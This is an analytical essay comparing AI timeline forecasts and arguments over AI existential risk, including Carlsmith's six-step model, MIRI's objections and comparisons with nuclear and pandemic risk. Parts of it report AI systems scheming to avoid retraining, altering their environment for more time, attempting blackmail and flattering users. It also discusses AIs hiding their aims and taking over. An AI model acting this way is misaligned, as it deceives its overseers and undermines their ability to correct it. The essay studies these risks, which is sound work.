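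The choice of threshold matters more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 9.3 doublings from 3.1 hours. AI would reach that length in May 2029 at the fast rate and September 2031 at the slow one. No measurement shows whether an AI that can do a month's task, or a year's, could replace a programmer. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo used to think that it would need an 80 percent horizon of three years. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut the requirement to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings, or more than six months, from his timeline without any change in the trend.

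Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians still differed by two years even though they nearly agreed on the doubling time, so most of that disagreement must be about the threshold and the later adjustments.

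The LEAP panel's answers are hard to reconcile with any steady trend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of 2026, when the record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert's date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030, which implies a doubling only about every two and a half years after 2026. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Some experts may have had a reason to expect progress to slow sharply after 2026, but I would be wary of inferring a considered theory from these figures, because each median comes from a separate question and few people work out the growth rate their answers imply.

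### When AI speeds up AI research

A time horizon indirectly measures how much AI helps the people who build it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a more direct measure, "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

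But present uplift is very uncertain. An earlier METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4, though they may overrate their own tools. Starting from 1.04 and keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers, the same calculation gives 44 months, or a date in 2030.

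The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. By then, Kokotajlo's median date for AI as good as top experts was November 2028, according to a reader who quoted it in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

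Three months later, new evidence moved the dates again. On 5 November, METR published a report on its 11-week investigation of Anthropic, for which it had access to internal data and staff. METR tracked an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on these figures AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

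Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for this had been about 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, according to a summary quoted by Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

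These dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group adopted a condition like this in August, after finding that its authors had been inconsistent about it. The LEAP and summit questions had no such condition, so someone who accepted the November forecast but expected governments to slow development could give a later date in either survey without contradicting that forecast.

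The evidence for the revision is substantial but rests heavily on one company and one index. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's 80 percent share would be an 8 percent gain, which would hardly justify moving anyone's timeline by years. The 80 percent is openly a guess, and the public report omits some of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 percent likely, and criticises people for believing what the companies had been saying only after METR's report.

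### What could hold it back

When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by a smaller factor. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI lets them produce eight times as much code but no more of anything else. In a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. That model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't, coding takes a sixteenth of each project's original time instead of half, the other work takes as long as before, and research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. In that case, even instant coding would at most double the pace of research.

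The same argument applies to computing power. A million automated researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, and a large training run takes time however skilled its designers are. The AI Futures group accepts part of this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow, which would slow progress, not counting any help from AI. In August the group changed its model to include the time needed to train new systems, which made a very fast takeoff less likely. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, allowed a 25 percent chance that unknown sequential steps would make the passage from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI take at least six months. Lifland added some delay in case useful training data become scarce.

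Their main reply is that AI can also relieve the shortages. An AI with better "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run, would learn more from the same chips. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland also expects AI to speed up the design and production of hardware. METR reported finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check this finding. Kokotajlo also argues, in the interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, that people who say deep learning is about to hit a wall have a terrible record. That is a fair reason to doubt the next such prediction, but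 it doesn't show that chips or experiments will never run short.

Another objection is that the measured trends exaggerate what AI can do at work. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real projects are messier. Ramez Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks at work than METR's chart suggests, and that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But METR's index for Anthropic also consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, so his objection applies to it.

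The gap between benchmark and real-world horizons matters more if it is growing. If real-world horizons were always a tenth of benchmark horizons, AI would reach any given threshold 3.3 doublings later, a delay of 13 months at the fast rate or 23 at the slow one. If the gap widens every month, as Naam reports, real-world ability is improving more slowly than benchmark performance, and the delay could be many years. Four months of data from one company cannot establish such a trend, but more data of this kind would do more to settle the question than another benchmark. The AI Futures authors have debated a related question, how quickly AI can spread through the economy, with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

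### Whose forecasts have done best?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

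Todd forecast faster progress than most, but his forecasts were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80 percent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

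The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

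He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a test's scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can be closer to a high one than it appears.

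Some forecasts were too cautious, but others were close. *AI 2027* predicted some of the fastest progress and has been among the most accurate. Events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted, according to an August 2026 estimate. In forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, volunteers' median prediction of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year was almost exactly right, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

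Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assumed a slowdown in benchmark progress, including much of the LEAP panel's spring forecast. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because most of the questions he scored concern test scores and revenue. Someone who accepts Naam's argument could predict both correctly and still expect AGI to be decades away.

### How much do timelines explain about risk?

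The summit survey found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between respondents' AGI timelines and their risk estimates, but it was badly suited to finding a strong one. Half of the respondents gave AGI dates within a five-year range, and nobody's median was later than 2045. They also estimated risk up to 2100, by which time nearly all of them would expect AGI to have existed for decades. When FRI brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045 and the sceptical group's was 2450. Timelines could matter far more to risk estimates when they differ that much.

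Different timelines can explain much of a disagreement about risk over the next decade or so, but little of one about risk over the whole century. Suppose two people agree that AGI, whenever it comes, would bring a 30 percent chance of catastrophe soon afterwards. One accepts the LEAP experts' figures, which imply a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 80 percent by 2100. The other is 90 percent sure of AGI by 2039 and certain of it by 2100. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe are then 6 and 27 percent by 2039, but 24 and 30 percent by 2100.

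The example assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Many people with short timelines think an early arrival is worse, because researchers and governments would have less time to prepare. The summit's answers on spending fit this view. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer.

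## What reasons do researchers give for high and low estimates of the risk?

If two people expect AGI in the same year but put the risk at 5 and 70 percent, they must disagree about what happens once such systems exist. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split the path to catastrophe into six steps. He gave each step a probability, so critics can say which probabilities they would change and by how much.

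### Carlsmith's six steps

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what they could do with power over people.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) and gave his own quick estimates for the same steps. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

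| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
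| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six steps | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith was unsure of his 5 percent estimate. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. If the first two steps are now considered certain because AI companies already sell agents that plan and act, his original figures for the other four give about 10 percent.

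Moderate differences at each step produce a large difference in the final estimate. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent (0.9⁶), while six at 60 percent each give 5 percent (0.6⁶). Two people could therefore agree that every step is more likely than not and still reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

Carlsmith and Soares differ most on whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and on whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a total loss of control. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's figures for those two steps, his estimate would rise from 5 to 27 percent. If he instead adopted only Soares's figure for the timelines step, it would rise to 7 percent. Timelines could still matter in another way, because Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

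Carlsmith's own explanation was that he gave more weight than Soares to hopeful possibilities on many questions at once, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves and how competently institutions behave. He remains fairly worried. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, which he was joining to help design the character of its model Claude.

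### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

MIRI's main objection to Carlsmith's method is that it tends to produce low numbers whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so they give each step a moderate one. If they assign 50 percent to every step, the product is 12.5 percent for a three-step argument and 1.6 percent for a six-step argument. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these two figures and worried that the format had produced it.

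People also forget to update their estimates for later steps on the assumption that earlier ones have happened. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of six steps is 95 percent likely, and if it is easy, each is 25 percent likely. Each step then has a 60 percent chance overall, and multiplying six of these gives 5 percent. The correct chance that all six happen is 37 percent, because if the early steps happen, alignment is probably hard and the later steps are likely to happen too.

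A list of required steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. The encyclopedia-style entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe to happen, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several failures is enough to cause one. Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound, but he doubted that the routes he had left out accounted for most of the risk, because nearly every story of AI catastrophe he knew included his steps.

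He also argued that some claims do require several things to happen. Winning the lottery just before being struck by lightning, for example, is unlikely however one describes it. An AI catastrophe requires that somebody builds the AI, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. Carlsmith's three-step version of the argument also gave about 5 percent, though by then he was used to thinking in six steps. Soares got 77 percent from three steps and 69 percent from six. That eight-point difference is much smaller than the gap of more than 60 points between him and Carlsmith, so the number of steps can't be the main reason they disagree.

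Splitting can also push an estimate of risk upwards. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the MIRI researcher Max Harms gives the example of a small yearly risk that adds up to a large one over a century. Soares argued that survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With moderate probabilities for each, humanity's chance of survival came to 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions were met. MIRI makes the same complaint about arguments for low risk.

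The objection is stronger when two steps rely on the same evidence. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, estimated a 2.6 percent risk from five stages. He gave a 70 percent chance that ordinary training would align superintelligence and, if it did not, a 70 percent chance that researchers would solve the problem. Harms objected that some of the methods researchers would use were the same ones that would already have failed. Lowering the second probability to 30 percent would raise the final estimate to about 6 percent, more than double the original but still far below MIRI's.

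### Must alignment work the first time?

MIRI argues that at some point an AI will be able to defeat humanity if it tries, and that from then on survival depends on the AI's goals and nobody can correct a mistake. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to space probes. Controllers lost contact with the *Mars Observer* after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Careful engineers had missed a fault that became fatal only in conditions the probe had never been in before.

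Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that although nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, people can learn from smaller failures, such as catching an AI in an attempted takeover. Humans also sometimes get a hard thing right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. The main question is therefore whether weaker AI systems are similar enough to the dangerous ones. Tests on weaker systems would be a poor guide if an AI behaved well only while it was weak.

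He also questions whether a single AI must ever be able to take over the world. Governments and companies could try to keep power widely spread and improve their defences as fast as AI improves. But defending against a very capable AI would probably require other very capable AIs, which might together be able to take over. Carlsmith thinks AIs will probably gain this collective ability if development continues unchecked. A takeover would then need many systems to act, but they might not have to plan it in advance. A war could make seizing power attractive to many of them at once, or one AI's visible attempt could prompt others to join.

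Optimists often reply that each generation of AI could help align a slightly more capable successor, so no one would have to align a superintelligence in a single step. The supervisors would improve along with the systems they supervise. This works only if the first AI in the chain is trustworthy and can detect its successors' faults.

MIRI is right that if an AI is able to defeat humanity, people's safety depends on it not wanting to. But that doesn't show how likely failure is, which depends on how much people have learned by the time such an AI exists. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes this middle position, accepting that AI takeover is plausible but rejecting Yudkowsky's probability of more than 98 percent.

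### Will training produce goals that last?

Worry about an AI's goals rests partly on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to stay in operation and gain resources and power. An AI could therefore resist being switched off without hating people. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems meant to prove instrumental convergence, including a theorem by Soares and a colleague. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace lists holes in the broader argument for AI risk. She first questions the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to have goals.

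MIRI's favourite evidence that training can go wrong is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but it gave them desires that only usually led to children, and people later invented condoms, which let them satisfy those desires without having children. Harms argues that AI training has the same weakness, because it reinforces whatever accompanied success and not just what the developers wanted. If people reward answers they like, an AI may learn to flatter them. If more time and computing power help it finish most tasks, it may come to pursue them for their own sake.

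But developers have an advantage over evolution because they can choose the training examples, think ahead about new situations, test the result and try again. Carlsmith therefore considers evolution weak evidence about what happens when intelligent people are trying to prevent the problem. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AIs will mostly do what their training rewards. Harms accepts that human foresight is an important difference but doubts that companies use it well enough. Nobody can train an AI directly on technologies that don't exist yet, just as evolution couldn't prepare humans for contraception.

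Researchers also disagree about how good an AI's values need to be. Harms asked whether Claude holds the right view on hard questions in ethics, and how anyone would know. A reader objected that an AI needs only to act well in the role people give it and avoid irreversible mistakes, which doesn't require having solved ethics. Harms agreed that an AI need not be perfect but wanted a higher standard than for humans, since an AI might gain far more power than any person. So how hard people think alignment is depends partly on how much power they expect AIs to have.

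Both sides cite the behaviour of current models. Bentham's Bulldog points to how friendly they generally are. Harms replies by citing the hostility of Microsoft's chatbot persona Sydney, the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the antisocial behaviour of xAI's Grok. He finds it more worrying that an automated research system from the company Sakana altered its own environment to get more time, and that Claude schemed in an experiment to avoid training that would have changed its values.

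Harms concedes that Claude is "shockingly good at behaving in nice ways" and that confusion could easily explain its attempts at blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that several earlier models seemed safe more because they hardly acted on their own than because they were nice.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, the company's case rests partly on the models' limited abilities. Those limits are a good reason to think today's models are safe, but they will stop being one as models improve. Evidence that models have good goals would be more reassuring about future models, but it is much harder to get.

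### Would failures give warning?

Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before any AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and expects people to learn from at least some of them. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so even a disaster of that size would leave humanity well able to recover.

Soares thinks AI would pass through this range too quickly. An AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might be nearly able to kill everyone. He gives the analogy of a project on which a million hours of work by six-year-olds would be useless but a million hours by 14-year-olds would not. If AI improved from one level to the other in a weekend, the world would get no useful warning. Carlsmith found this partly persuasive and considered raising his probability that a trillion-dollar failure would lead to a total loss of control. Faster progress strengthens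 Soares's argument because it leaves less time between a dangerous failure and a fatal one.

An AI might also hide its aims. Carlsmith accepts that a system with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk. Harms adds that an AI's first thoughts of takeover may not look sinister, because it might sincerely conclude that it needs more influence to help more people.

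Critics say this makes the theory impossible to test. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* discusses this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. One of its readers replied that an AI that knew it could not yet escape or survive alone would have little reason to try. On that view, the absence of takeover attempts so far is weak evidence of safety.

The reply is reasonable, but if bad behaviour in tests raises someone's estimate of the risk, then by the laws of probability good behaviour has to lower it at least a little. Harms says that he would not believe current models were aligned even if everything seemed fine. That is consistent as long as a long run of good behaviour would make him somewhat less worried. The critics need to say how a dangerous but patient AI would behave differently from a safe one in the same tests.

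### Could a hostile AI kill everyone?

Soares thinks superior intelligence would be enough for an AI to kill everyone. He says it could earn money online and hire people it never meets to make molecules. It could then design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every human body and kill all their hosts at the same moment. He argues that living cells already contain machinery that builds complex molecules, so the main obstacle is working out the design.

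Carlsmith found such stories much harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking. Persuasion, economic success or control of ordinary weapons would leave people more chances to fight back. He also pointed out that technologies usually improve gradually. The first powered planes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet. If dangerous technology develops like that, defenders will see early versions and have time to prepare. Soares answered that someone 90 percent of the way to a decisive technology does not have 90 percent of its power.

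Defence could be difficult even if most AIs were on humanity's side. Harms suggests that one rogue system might threaten everyone with "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Whether the other AIs could stop it depends on whether attack or defence is easier with such weapons, which nobody knows.

How AI could kill everyone matters less to estimates of AI takeover than to estimates of extinction. Carlsmith's argument requires only that humans permanently lose power, and people might hand that power over themselves. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes how this could happen. A company that let AI make its decisions would save money and act faster, its competitors would have to do the same, and people would find it hard to take back the decisions they had given up. Someone who considers killer nanomachines absurd should therefore lower their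 estimate of extinction more than their estimate of takeover.

No experiment can safely show whether an AI could kill everyone, but people can test the separate abilities that an attack would need, such as hacking and designing pathogens. These tests could show that a particular kind of attack was possible long before they could rule out every kind.

### Would governments and companies act in time?

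Soares used COVID-19 as an example of how society handles warnings. He called it a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although its benefits were doubtful and only a few academics defended it. AI has much larger benefits and far richer defenders. He imagined a company that found its AI planning to kill everyone and retrained it until the plans stopped appearing, or one that released an unsafe system because a foreign government already had a copy.

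Carlsmith found the comparison with virus research fairly compelling, but thought the discovery of such a plan would cause much more alarm. He pointed to nuclear power, where accidents much smaller than the pandemic led to a strong public reaction and heavy regulation. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change things, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be strong enough to kill 50 million people yet too weak to kill everyone.

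Much of their disagreement about governments is therefore about whether there will be a clear warning. MIRI's complaint is about links like this between steps. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will improve very suddenly should expect fewer warnings, a weaker government response and less time for alignment research, and should raise several of Carlsmith's probabilities together.

Companies could also slow deployment before any disaster. Carlsmith expected long delays between building an advanced system and using it widely, because of regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology. He doubted that an army would give the first advanced AI it got control of its nuclear weapons. But competition pushes companies to move faster, and as early as March 2023 Anthropic warned that this could encourage them to release unsafe systems, according to The Rundown AI.

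Harms describes MIRI's aim as a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. MIRI now puts its main hope in this kind of response, which Soares doubted in 2021. Harms thinks it would be hard for people to stop after a late warning, because they would have to notice the danger, cooperate, win against the AI and then permanently give up a technology that already existed. An early ban would avoid the fight with the AI, but governments would have to agree to it on weaker evidence.

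### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Severin Field tested one explanation for low estimates, that many experts don't know the arguments for high ones. He surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

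In the survey's detailed results, 21 percent of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. The survey's best-known figure, that only 21 percent had heard of the idea, comes from its abstract and is incorrect.

People who knew less about AI safety concepts also tended to worry less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the overall link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

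Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The survey's correlation between knowing AI safety terms and being worried about AI can't establish that, because worry may lead people to read about AI safety. The sample also included around ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the other respondents, and the correlation is small enough that they could account for much of it.

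The questions also measured vocabulary as much as understanding. Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which means many accepted a central part of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. The most worried people also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, but that is equally weak evidence that fear of AI comes from ignorance of how it works.

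Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect. He randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to show that the readings had an effect. Only 87 people took part in the experiment, and none spent more than a few minutes reading, so longer study might still change minds. But if the sceptics had just been unfamiliar with the arguments, reading them for the first time should probably have made more difference. Many of the experts also gave substantive reasons for doubt. For example, only 27 percent thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, and someone who rejects that has a reason to worry less about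 today's AI companies, however much safety literature they read.

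## How does AI risk compare with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

Some forecasters have given numerical estimates of the risk from several hazards. Their estimates help show whether someone who gives a high figure for AI thinks AI is unusually dangerous or thinks civilisation is fragile in general.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known comparison is Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his best guess at the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, a hundredth of his figure for AI. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

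Ord wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* called even that margin surprisingly narrow and asked what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes control, but he also mentions people misusing powerful AI or gradually handing decisions over to it. If the 1 in 10 leaves those out, his full estimate for AI must be higher.

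In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed the main hazards. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much. He said climate risk had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes reduced the chance of extreme warming, which had accounted for much of the existential risk from climate change.

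Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had stopped its support. Ord's estimate for nuclear war had been low partly because there was no known scientific way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause human extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

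Ord thought that pandemic risk and AI risk had each improved in some ways and worsened in others. Laboratories had produced Covid vaccines within a year, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. The largest technology companies had begun to race each other on AI, but Ord was somewhat reassured that language models had learned a great deal about human values from text and did not have to act on their own. That reassurance is now out of date, since companies sell language models as agents.

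### The 2022 tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about several hazards in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month exercise in which few participants changed their minds. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table of tournament forecasts takes its medians from Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with FRI, FRI's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and Bridget Williams's write-up of the results on disease.

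| Hazard | Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% | About 3.3% |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.01% |
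| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

Experts on AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens each forecast the risk from their own field. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, and nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8 percent. Across all experts, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by then was 20 percent. FRI left climate change out of the tournament on expert advice, because its effects would be too slow to kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

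Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio between nuclear and natural risks, but not on the other ratios between hazards, although Hadshar and FRI wrote that they did. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs. Ord ranked engineered pandemics second to AI and 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons second and thought them several times more likely than pathogens to cause extinction.

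The experts' figure for pathogens is the least reliable in the table. FRI kept this question out of the main tournament because it feared detailed discussion would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. FRI had recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than most people in their field.

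### Which outcome, and by when?

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to cause extinction. They apparently thought a catastrophe of that size was more likely to end in extinction if AI caused it. Dividing their median forecasts puts the chance at roughly one in six for AI and about one in 54 for nuclear weapons.

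They gave mostly geographical reasons for the low nuclear ratio. A war between great powers would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Some argued similarly that an AI would gain little from hunting down remote communities. Others thought an AI might make the Earth uninhabitable, as in Greenblatt's main route to extinction, and distance would not protect anyone from that.

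Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is compatible with serious worry about it, because he thinks disasters that kill billions are much more likely than ones from which humanity never recovers (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of*, 2020).

The experts rated AI the most likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction, but its lead over nuclear weapons was proportionally much smaller for catastrophe (12 percent against 8) than for extinction (3 percent against 0.55). People may overrate the hazard they study, but there is little sign of that in the forecasts of nuclear catastrophe, where experts from other fields also gave 8 percent.

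The forecast's deadline can also change which risk ranks higher. For 2030, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and ten times as likely to cause extinction. For 2050, they thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* (McAleese, 2022) explains the difference using Nick Bostrom's distinction between "state risks" and "step risks". Nuclear war is a state risk, which builds up every year that the weapons exist, while superintelligence is a step risk, concentrated around the time when somebody first builds it. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, which helps to explain their very low AI figure for 2030. In a follow-up survey, they raised their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070.

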